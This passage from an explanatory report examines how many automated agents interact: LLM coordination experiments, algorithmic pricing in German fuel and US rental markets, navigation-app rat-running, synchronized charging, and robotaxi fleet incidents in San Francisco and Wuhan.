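The Speed Planner also had to rely on a commercial traffic feed that was about three minutes late and averaged speeds over stretches of roughly half a mile. Stop-and-go waves typically travel backwards at about 15 to 20 km/h, or 750 metres to one kilometre in three minutes. By the time the feed showed a wave in one stretch, the wave was usually in the next. The hundred cars reported their own speeds every second, and the planner used these reports to correct the feed's data.

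The clearest result comes from the 2023 paper *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, which tested a simpler, hand-written rule on one of the hundred vehicles. It presents evidence that this car dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. Only 1 to 3% of vehicles were automated, so each had between 30 and 100 human-driven vehicles around it, which is much closer to real conditions than a ring of 21 cars.

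*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the learned controller smoothed traffic in the field. The benefit to a whole motorway is harder to establish, because traffic varies more from day to day than a few vehicles are likely to change it. A more recent paper, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), still estimates the possible benefit instead of measuring it. It generated over 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of camera data on the same road, and researchers can use these trajectories to calculate what smoother driving might save.

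Lee and colleagues designed the system so that they could swap controllers at short notice, sometimes using data less than 24 hours old. They had spent years on simulations, but they explain that they might not fully understand the dynamics of the road, or their ability to control them, until testing began. A city that plans to admit a new fleet could take the same precaution, but it would learn little from a small first deployment if the effect appears only at scale.

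CIRCLES is an example of emergence that is favourable for a city, because it improved the flow of traffic (at least around some cars) without requiring other drivers to do anything. But it depended on one team that controlled all the automated cars and wanted smoother traffic for everyone. Competing robotaxi companies would first have to agree on a common target.

### Language models with different rules of the road

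The experiments with language models test how programs with general knowledge coordinate when nobody has written rules for how they interact. They are not tests of today's cruise-controlled cars, which language models do not steer.

Hammond and colleagues' experiment on driving conventions is the closest to city traffic. They tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, to American driving rules and another to Indian ones. American drivers usually pull over to the right for an ambulance and Indian drivers to the left, so two cars following different rules on the same road can block the path they are both trying to clear. The tuned models failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models.

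The difference is too large to be due to chance. Each rule works among cars that share it, as in the earlier example of two fleets on a sloping street, so specialising the models made them worse as a pair.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a city, because the experiment used only a few agents and the driving took place in text. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the failure rates are almost no guide to how current models would perform. Any company licensed to drive in San Francisco will also train its cars on Californian rules, which removes this particular clash. Differences could remain in habits that the law doesn't settle, such as how far a car creeps into a junction before it gives way. A newer model may know both conventions and still follow the one that its training rewarded, so the same mechanism could cause failures in newer models, although the rates will differ.

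Later work has looked for remedies. In *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play*, Cui and colleagues (2025) let simulated cars with language models send each other messages in ordinary language when they had to cooperate to avoid a collision or keep traffic moving. Models that discussed each attempt afterwards and learned from it coordinated better than models without this practice. This suggests that communication can help, but simulated cars have more time to exchange messages than real ones. Two real cars approaching each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, close a 50-metre gap in 1.8 seconds.

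### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of models can also settle on a convention without being told which one to choose. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger group. After enough rounds, nearly all the agents used the same name.

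More surprisingly, some groups strongly preferred one name even though the agents had no preference when they started. A simplified version of the game shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and half of the agents start with each. When two agents disagree, the one that said A switches with probability 0.5, and the one that said B with probability 0.6. The number of agents who say A changes only if exactly one of the pair switches:

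- A gains an agent with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- A loses an agent with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

This is a random walk with a slight drift towards A. In a group of *N* agents that starts evenly split, A wins with probability 1/(1 + (2/3)^(*N*/2)), which is 60% for two agents and 99% for 24. The bias is in how the agents respond to disagreement, so it only becomes visible once they interact. Someone who asked each agent for its first choice would find an even split and no sign of bias.

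Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always gave the same new name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group abandoned its old convention. The number needed depended on the model and on how strong the old convention was.

Something similar could happen on the road. If cars learned from each other who goes first in a narrow street, they might settle on a workable rule without a standards committee. But a fleet that never changed its behaviour could impose its own rule on everyone else, without the city having any part in the decision. This is speculative for now, because a naming game has no pedestrians, players lose only points when a round fails, and companies decide when their cars' software changes. The result applies more directly to language-model agents that negotiate bookings or deliveries with each other. Developers can copy a model cheaply, as Hammond and colleagues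 point out, so thousands of these agents could share the same slight tendency.

### Five agents and a lake

Everyone gains from agreeing on a name. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) studies a harder case, in which each agent gains from taking more than its share. Its simulation, GovSim, gives five language-model agents a common resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Every month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit.

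The group can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which is 10 tonnes per agent. If each agent takes 12 tonnes instead, the first catch leaves 40 tonnes, which grow back to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tonnes and empty the lake. A catch of 12 tonnes looks nearly as cautious as one of 10, so an agent that doesn't calculate ahead could easily empty the lake by accident.

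All but the strongest models failed to keep the shared resource going, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Discussion between the agents helped, as did a prompt asking each agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did. Failure therefore depended on the setting as well as the models.

Follow-up studies have had mixed results. Curvo and colleagues (2025), in a reproducibility study of GovSim, confirmed that large models could cooperate where small ones failed, and found that in mixed groups the better models could influence the weaker ones to behave similarly. This is encouraging for a city where agents come from many companies. However, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) used a related game in which agents pay into a common fund and can punish those who don't. It found that models that reason at length before they answer, such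 as OpenAI's o1, cooperated much less than some ordinary models. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily cooperate better with other agents in a city. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so either pattern may have changed.

The fishing lake is also an imperfect model of the resources that urban systems share. If thirty robotaxis want ten public chargers, twenty have to wait, but the chargers are not used up. Road space also becomes available again once the queue clears. A neighbourhood battery is more like the lake, because a few agents that drain it in the afternoon can leave nothing for the homes that need it during a power cut that evening.

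## Statistical evidence from prices, traffic and electricity demand

Pricing software, navigation apps and smart thermostats have been widely used for years, so researchers can compare places and periods in which they were more or less common. These comparisons cover ordinary customers rather than drivers on a test track. But companies rarely announce when they start using such software, so researchers often have to infer its use from the behaviour they want to explain.

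### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report price changes in real time to a government unit, which shares them with apps and navigation devices so that motorists can find cheap fuel. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 2016 to 2018 to study AI pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. Most of this software probably counts as autonomous, because its developers say that a large majority of customers let it run without human intervention, according to a summary by two of the same economists (Clark and Ershov 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

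No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. They tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified. Some of these shifts must have coincided by chance, but chance would spread such cases over the whole period, and most occurred in mid-2017.

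Adopters may also differ from other stations, for example by having better managers. The economists reasoned that a brand's head office often helps its stations install new technology, whatever the local conditions. They therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would adopt, then estimated the effect of predicted adoption. The estimate would still be biased if some brands had changed their pricing policy in 2017 for another reason.

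Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 9% on average. The effect depended on the competition:

- Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant change in margin.
- Where one of two rivals adopted, margins didn't change.
- Where both adopted, margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre.

Prices in the last group rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

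Better forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, because software that only predicted demand or wholesale costs should also help a station with no competitors. The increase is better described as an interaction effect, since it disappears if a person sets the prices at either station.

The timing suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. By then, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Speed of response was one of the signs used to identify adopters, which weakens this evidence, but that wouldn't explain why only the response to cuts changed. Also, a rise that began a year after mid-2017 could be observed in only about six months of data.

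The estimates changed as the research developed. An earlier version, listed under Assad's name, estimated that margins rose 28% when two rivals both adopted. The version accepted by a journal used four signs of adoption, including responses to the weather and to oil prices, and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. According to Clark and Ershov, it found an average increase of about 15%, and almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the published article, kept the main finding that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts, so this pattern is more certain than the size of the increase.

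### How programs can learn not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) demonstrated a possible mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their simulation, two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program kept a table that estimated, for every combination of last round's prices, the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, and then it updated the table:

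new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit.

The programs couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they typically ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over normal competition. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds.

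A quick response makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €10 an hour at a high price and €6 at a low one, and a station that undercuts the other earns €15 until its rival responds. If the rival takes a day, undercutting earns an extra €120, which 30 hours of low prices would wipe out. If the rival's software responds within six minutes, the gain is at most 50 cents, which less than eight minutes of low prices would wipe out. Germany's price feed, introduced to help motorists, also lets the software detect a rival's cut almost immediately.

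The simulation only loosely resembles a real petrol station. Its programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, and at ten price changes a day, even 100,000 rounds would take about 27 years. Commercial software is first trained on past data, which may shorten the process, but its makers disclose little about how it works.

Economists also disagree about whether such software generally leads to collusion. Clark and Ershov cite work showing that the result depends on how the programs learn and which programs compete with each other. Better demand forecasts can make a high price harder to sustain, because a firm can identify the best moment to undercut its rivals. Assad and colleagues cite other research showing that prices can rise without collusion, for instance when several programs make the same mistake while experimenting.

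The software the German rivals used is also unknown. If they bought from different suppliers, their programs probably learned to respond to each other, as in the simulation. If they had the same supplier, its software could have coordinated their prices more directly. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities find out by carrying out a census of pricing software.

### Rents and a shared supplier

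In American rental housing, researchers know more about who used which program. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected the names of adopters by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media. They matched these with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings, and about a quarter of them used pricing software. (The data list only each building's manager in 2019, so some early adopters may be misclassified.)

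Two programs, RealPage's YieldStar and a rival called LRO, dominated the market until 2017. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but apparently kept the two separate for some time. Both programs recommended rents to property managers, who reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the recommendations. The software only advised, so it would not meet a strict test of autonomy, but a manager who accepts nearly every recommendation adds little independent judgement.

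During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than comparable buildings without it, which could benefit tenants. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty flats. Both results would be expected if the software simply responded to the market faster than people did, but the higher rents and emptier buildings in the recovery could also mean that landlords had stopped competing.

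Calder-Wang and Kim first tried to separate the two explanations by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster responses alone should make rents and occupancy move in the same direction. Strong local demand can't easily explain the result either, because it should fill flats as well as raise rents. Differences in costs could still explain it, so the economists then estimated how tenants choose between buildings.

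The typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants when it alone raises rent by 1%. When all the buildings in the data raise rent by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%, because tenants have fewer places to go. A program that maximises each landlord's own profit should therefore recommend lower rents than one that maximises the combined profit of all its customers.

For 2009 to 2017, a statistical test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same program, whether YieldStar or LRO, but found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs. After the takeover, the test couldn't distinguish full coordination from competition. These results suggest that the coordination came from the shared supplier rather than from separate programs learning from each other.

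The test only compares how well two models fit the data, and it can't identify how coordination came about. Programmers may have designed the software to maximise joint profit, or the programs may have learned to do so. The coordination could also have come from a statistical error in the software. RealPage said it used anonymised rent data to estimate how demand responds to price. If the software mistook how demand responds when rents rise generally for how it responds when a single building raises its rent, it would recommend rents that were too high, even if nobody intended this. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and say that their findings can't establish whether anyone broke the law.

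Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling data can also change prices without collusion, while each landlord still sets rents in its own interest. A landlord may charge more after learning that demand is strong across the city, or less after learning that it is weak.

The cost to tenants is uncertain. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.90 a month to the rent of the average affected flat in 2019. For 4.2 million flats, this comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which doesn't match its monthly total. The estimate would have been $53.10 a month per flat if YieldStar and LRO had also coordinated with each other.

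*The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, put the cost higher, at $70 a month per flat, or more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. These figures are from a summary by the housing charity NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Like the lower estimate, this one covers only the effect of coordination and leaves out any benefit from more responsive prices.

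In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that landlords gain less from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full, because they have little room for tenants who leave a rival landlord. If they are right, estimates of the effect should be low in a market where most flats are occupied.

### The case against RealPage

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and the US Department of Justice brought its own case in August 2024. The department and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage agreed to stop using confidential data to help landlords set rents but did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

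The tenants' federal class action ended with settlements of nearly $360 million, and a court filing of October 15, 2026 recorded their approval (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate. Some litigation continues. RealPage had argued that its settlement with the Department of Justice left the states with nothing to pursue, and the states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

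The settlements do not resolve whether it is illegal for competitors to use a common pricing program. According to the law firm Crowell's briefing *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the Justice Department holds that it needs no evidence of a secret deal or direct communication between landlords. Crowell adds that federal appeals courts are divided over such cases. One recently revived claims against casino hotels in Atlantic City.

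A ban on pooling confidential data would do little about what happened in Germany, where the programs could use prices that stations had to publish by law. Clark and Ershov say that most countries' competition laws wouldn't forbid a company from adopting pricing software on its own, even if the programs learned to keep prices high. The rent case is easier to regulate because the regulator can order one supplier to change its product. Even so, about three and a half years passed between the first lawsuits and the approval of the federal settlement.

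### Shortcuts through residential streets

The statistical evidence on navigation apps is much weaker, although complaints about them are widespread. In simulations, the apps can concentrate traffic on a few roads, but it is hard to measure how many real drivers they send down a particular street.

Residents can notice a change that the app's users barely feel. Suppose a main road carries 2,000 cars an hour and a side street carries 50. If the app diverts 5% of the main road's cars onto the side street, traffic there triples to 150 cars an hour. The main road still carries 1,900, a drop that could easily be lost in normal day-to-day variation. A citywide average would probably not show the change at all.

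A traffic counter on the side street would count the extra cars but not show why their drivers chose the route. Roadworks, new housing or more commuters could have the same effect, and some drivers already knew the shortcut before they used an app. Navigation apps also spread gradually and almost everywhere, so there is no clear adoption date and no obvious group of towns without them. A better test would compare similar streets before and after an app stopped recommending some of them.

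In January 2018, Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to most non-residents during rush hours, with fines of $200. Navigation apps could then treat those streets as closed. Local shops complained that they were losing customers. Later that year, a state judge struck down the restrictions because the town hadn't obtained the state's approval. Even perfect traffic counts would measure the effect of the closures on all through traffic, so they couldn't isolate the share that the apps had caused.

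Other cities have made smaller changes. Fremont, in California, banned some turns into residential areas at busy times, and Los Angeles made part of Baxter Street, one of its steepest, one-way after residents complained about the drivers apps were sending there. Such rules work because apps normally avoid illegal routes. They may also push traffic into the next neighbourhood, so a city has to count cars there too to judge whether the measure succeeded.

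If the residents are right about the cause, the harm is an interaction effect, since one driver taking a shortcut bothers nobody. It also reflects the companies' deliberate choice to rank routes mainly by the user's travel time, which gives no weight to the people who live along those routes.

### Chargers and thermostats that switch on together

Simultaneous charging is easier to detect than diverted traffic because electricity meters record demand at least hourly and cheap tariffs start at known times. The EV Project, an American study that recorded when thousands of electric car owners charged, found an early example around San Francisco. Demand from home chargers there jumped at midnight, when a cheap rate began. In Nashville, where drivers had no cheap night rate, demand peaked in the evening. Any difference in drivers' habits between the two cities is unlikely to explain a jump at exactly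 the hour when the price falls.

In a field experiment reported in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown, Myers and colleagues (2024) compared drivers who had cheaper off-peak electricity with drivers whose charging was managed by a central service. The cheaper hours moved charging away from the usual peak but created new, larger peaks when many cars charged at once. These peaks overloaded local equipment more often. Central management avoided this, and the drivers tolerated it well.

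Because this was an experiment, differences between the drivers are much less likely to explain the result than in the comparison of Nashville and San Francisco. The new peak was an interaction effect like the one in the earlier charging example. The utility chose the cheap hours but presumably did not intend the peak.

Thermostats can behave alike because they share a factory setting. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, Lee and Zhang (2022) studied data from smart thermostats in New York State homes. Many thermostats lowered the temperature overnight and raised it again at about the same time in the morning, partly because of their default schedules. Lee and Zhang calculated that the combined demand could strain the grid if these homes switched to electric heating.

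The schedules in this study come from real homes, but the strain on the grid is a projection. People tend to get up at similar times, so some of the morning peak would occur even with ordinary thermostats. The defaults are still shared software, and a manufacturer could spread out the start times with an update.

Smart thermostats can also reduce peaks in demand. In a randomised trial in Ontario, Blonz, Palmer, Wichman and Wietelman found that thermostats that automatically responded to electricity prices cut heating and cooling when prices were high. But if a utility turns down thousands of air conditioners on a hot afternoon and releases them all at once, they may all run at the same time to cool the homes again.

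In Britain, home car chargers must normally wait a random time before starting, so that they don't all start at once and no single company has to control them. Central management can do more because it can take account of which cars share a transformer, but it also makes every charger depend on the same service, so a faulty instruction could switch on thousands at once.

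## Incidents with robotaxi fleets, 2022 to 2026

The robotaxis in a fleet, like centrally managed chargers, all depend on one company's staff and computers, and this dependence has stranded many of them at once on several occasions. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer them. This is the clearest example of serious harm from an interaction effect among robotaxis. In Wuhan in March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic, probably because they had lost contact with the company's computers, so this looks like a common-mode failure. In most of the smaller incidents, a car made a mistake it would have made even with no other robotaxi nearby.

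### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day:

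- From noon, some signals were out, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble crossing.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.
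- The next day it resumed service, except in areas that still had no power.

The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set a few minutes before five, and unlit junctions may have been harder for the cars to judge. The outage may also have spread, or Saturday evening traffic may have grown.

Waymo introduced the confirmation rule when its service was much smaller. The company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes it as an early precaution that had worked well in smaller outages. The rule failed without being changed, because the number of cars following it had grown and one evening nearly all of them had reason to use it at once.

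Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's timeline, the suspension came 55 minutes after the surge, and the company had known since about 3 p.m. that the outage was affecting its buildings. Suspending rides doesn't take cars off the street, because each car still has to reach a depot or a parking space, perhaps through more dark junctions. The best time to suspend service was therefore while the staff could still keep up.

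In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The order of rescue matters in such a jam, because if car A is stuck behind car B and both have asked for help, an assistant who answers A first can't get it moving. Smith suggests that the jam may be hard to clear when a company treats each car as independent of the others.

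Smith wrote within days of the blackout and could only guess why help came so late. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. The last explanation is best supported by Waymo's account, in which the company described a backlog and mentioned no lost connections. Waymo later told a city hearing that it was creating a way to rank operational problems by urgency, which suggests its earlier method was inadequate.

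The general problem was foreseeable, although Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge. In an August 2023 presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials listed traffic signal outages among the events in which robotaxis needed to respond faster to people directing traffic. They added that an officer in the middle of a junction can't safely walk away to talk to a remote adviser about a single car. A drill with several hundred simulated requests would probably have exposed the shortage of staff.

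### Cars, stops and retrievals

Published figures for the blackout range from two vehicles to about 1,600, largely because they measure different things. The city's figures come from its transportation authority, SFCTA, which summarized a March 2026 hearing.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
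| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Waymo |
| At least 63 | Times when somebody had to go and retrieve a car | SFCTA |
| At least 3 | Cars that directly hindered emergency services | SFCTA |
| 2 | Cars that firefighters, police or other emergency staff moved themselves | Both |

The 829 cars made 1,593 stops, an average of 1.9 each. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) repeats a newspaper figure of 1,600 vehicles. Both figures are almost certainly counts of stops, because Waymo didn't have that many cars in the area.

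Waymo says that in over 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops, and the city also counted 63 retrievals. Some of those cars were parked out of the way, so not all 63 blocked a street.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't account for how long the cars stood still. A car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove away would count among the 96%. If every stop had lasted just the two-minute minimum, the stops would total 53 hours. The true total must be higher, but Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

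Waymo also warns that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some followed erratic driving by other people or ordinary traffic conditions, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so the company argues that the total doesn't indicate its effect on traffic. This is partly fair, because Waymo reported in a blog post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at one of them, over three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. But if the stationary vehicle was another Waymo, as in the pictures Smith described, the stop behind it was part of the same jam, and the filing doesn't count such stops separately.

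The most serious harm was to the emergency services. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed crews responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. This seems inconsistent with a trouble-free first few hours, but both accounts could be true because crews may have kept arriving at the fire until the evening, and Waymo's statement covers only how its cars handled dark signals.

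Emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. San Francisco's dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's local television report *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that emergency workers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis (quoted in Gioino (2026), *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

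The disruption during the blackout was an interaction effect by both thought experiments introduced at the start. A single Waymo among ordinary drivers would have requested confirmation, received it promptly and crossed. If the other cars had been in cities with working signals, they would not have stopped. The harm arose because each car's request made the others wait longer and each standing car could block the next. The cars' shared design made this much more likely, since it led hundreds of them to request the same confirmation at once. This explanation is compatible with Koopman's, as he identifies who could have prevented the overload. Waymo could have done so with more staff, fewer requests or an earlier decision to stop.

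### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday, police in Wuhan began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the road and couldn't move. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the statement police had issued by early the next morning. Their preliminary finding was a "system failure", and they were still investigating the exact cause. All the passengers had got out safely, and nobody was hurt.

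Some passengers were stuck for a long time. The Hong Kong news report *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (HK01) describes a Mr Lu, whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The car eventually drove itself to the roadside, but he left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 p.m. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes another passenger, who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service and was told to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found somebody to drive the car away. Videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

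The police finding is very broad, and all the more specific explanations come from the press:

- Customer service and a recorded message in one car blamed a network problem.
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that a break in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes his view.
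- Unnamed people in the industry told a Chinese newspaper that something unexpected had probably triggered the cars' safety self-check.
- iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, states as fact that the cars lost their connection to the cloud and stopped where they were. It names no source for this.

These explanations could all be true, because a lost connection might have triggered the self-check. Mr Lu's experience, though only one passenger's account, also fits a communication problem, since a car that can later drive itself to the roadside has working driving software. On April 2, the city promised to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

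The number of cars is uncertain too. Reuters traces "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video, not to the written police statement. The Associated Press's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the preliminary investigation. iFeng gives 80 to 100, and Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) reports only "dozens".

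Estimates of the whole Wuhan fleet differ even more. Sing Tao Headline puts it at about 400 cars, and Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, at more than 1,000. If 100 cars stopped, that was between roughly a tenth and a quarter of the fleet. Some of the others were presumably parked or charging at nine in the evening. But if many were still driving normally, the fault can't have been a complete loss of the central system, and the cars that stopped must have differed in some way from those that didn't. Only the company's records could show whether this was the case.

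The classification is the same whichever press explanation is right. A lost connection and a badly designed self-check would both be common-mode failures, because the cars would have stopped even if they had been far apart. The classification would change if the cars had overloaded the central system with their own messages, but none of these reports suggests that they did.

The designers may also have intended the cars to stop, since a stop in the lane is the simplest minimal risk condition. Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over. That would have been much safer on an elevated road, provided a car could still find and reach the roadside without a connection.

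In San Francisco, the cars were apparently still connected but had no one to answer them. More assistants would have helped there, but probably not in Wuhan if the cars could not reach them. Passengers in Wuhan did face an overloaded or broken help line, though, which made a technical fault much worse for them.

Apollo Go suspended service throughout the city the next day. By early August, passengers could again call cars in three districts, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The status of the service in the autumn is less clear. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) says that parts of the city had gradually regained service, but also that local officials described road tests in November as preparation for a phased return.

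### Fireworks and floods

Traffic gridlocked San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), which relies partly on local television reports, describes dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock. Several ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks. One resident said he had been in the traffic for two hours. At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire.

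A crowd leaving a fireworks display can cause gridlock without any robotaxis, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of this jam was due to Waymo. The dead batteries are stronger evidence of a problem with the fleet. If a stationary robotaxi uses 4 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, two hours in traffic would use 8 kWh, less than a tenth of the 90 kWh battery in the Jaguars that Waymo has long used. On that assumption, the cars that ran out either spent far longer in traffic or were already low when they got stuck. The second seems more likely after a busy holiday. If so, the fleet's recharging rule left too little in reserve for an evening of heavy traffic, which would be a common-mode failure. Driving over a lit firework is a component failure, because the car would do it on an otherwise empty street.

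On November 18, 2026, a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on downtown San Francisco, nearly the average for the whole month. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance, but Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five Waymo cars still got stuck. One stopped in front of a gushing manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, forcing other drivers into deeper water. At about 10:20 a.m., a passenger reported that his robotaxi had taken an hour and a half to cross part of the city and had pulled over around ten times. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

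Each of these cars would have met the same water if it had been the only robotaxi in the city. There is no report that remote staff were overwhelmed, but helping even one car could take a long time. Slashdot quotes a newspaper account of a passenger whose car stopped at a flooded junction. Three specialists tried in turn to move it and took half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane. At that rate, 100 stranded cars would take 50 hours of specialist work. A storm that blocked more streets at once could overload the staff with far fewer cars than the blackout did, because freeing a car from a flood takes much longer than confirming that a junction is clear.

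Waymo's response to flooding also suggests that fixing one fault might expose another. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened the limits on where they could drive in bad weather. A car in Atlanta later drove into a flooded street despite a software update, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In San Francisco, the reported problem was mostly cars stopping in front of water, which may partly result from the stricter limits. Stopping is safer than driving in, but a car that stops in the last dry lane is a hazard to everybody behind it.

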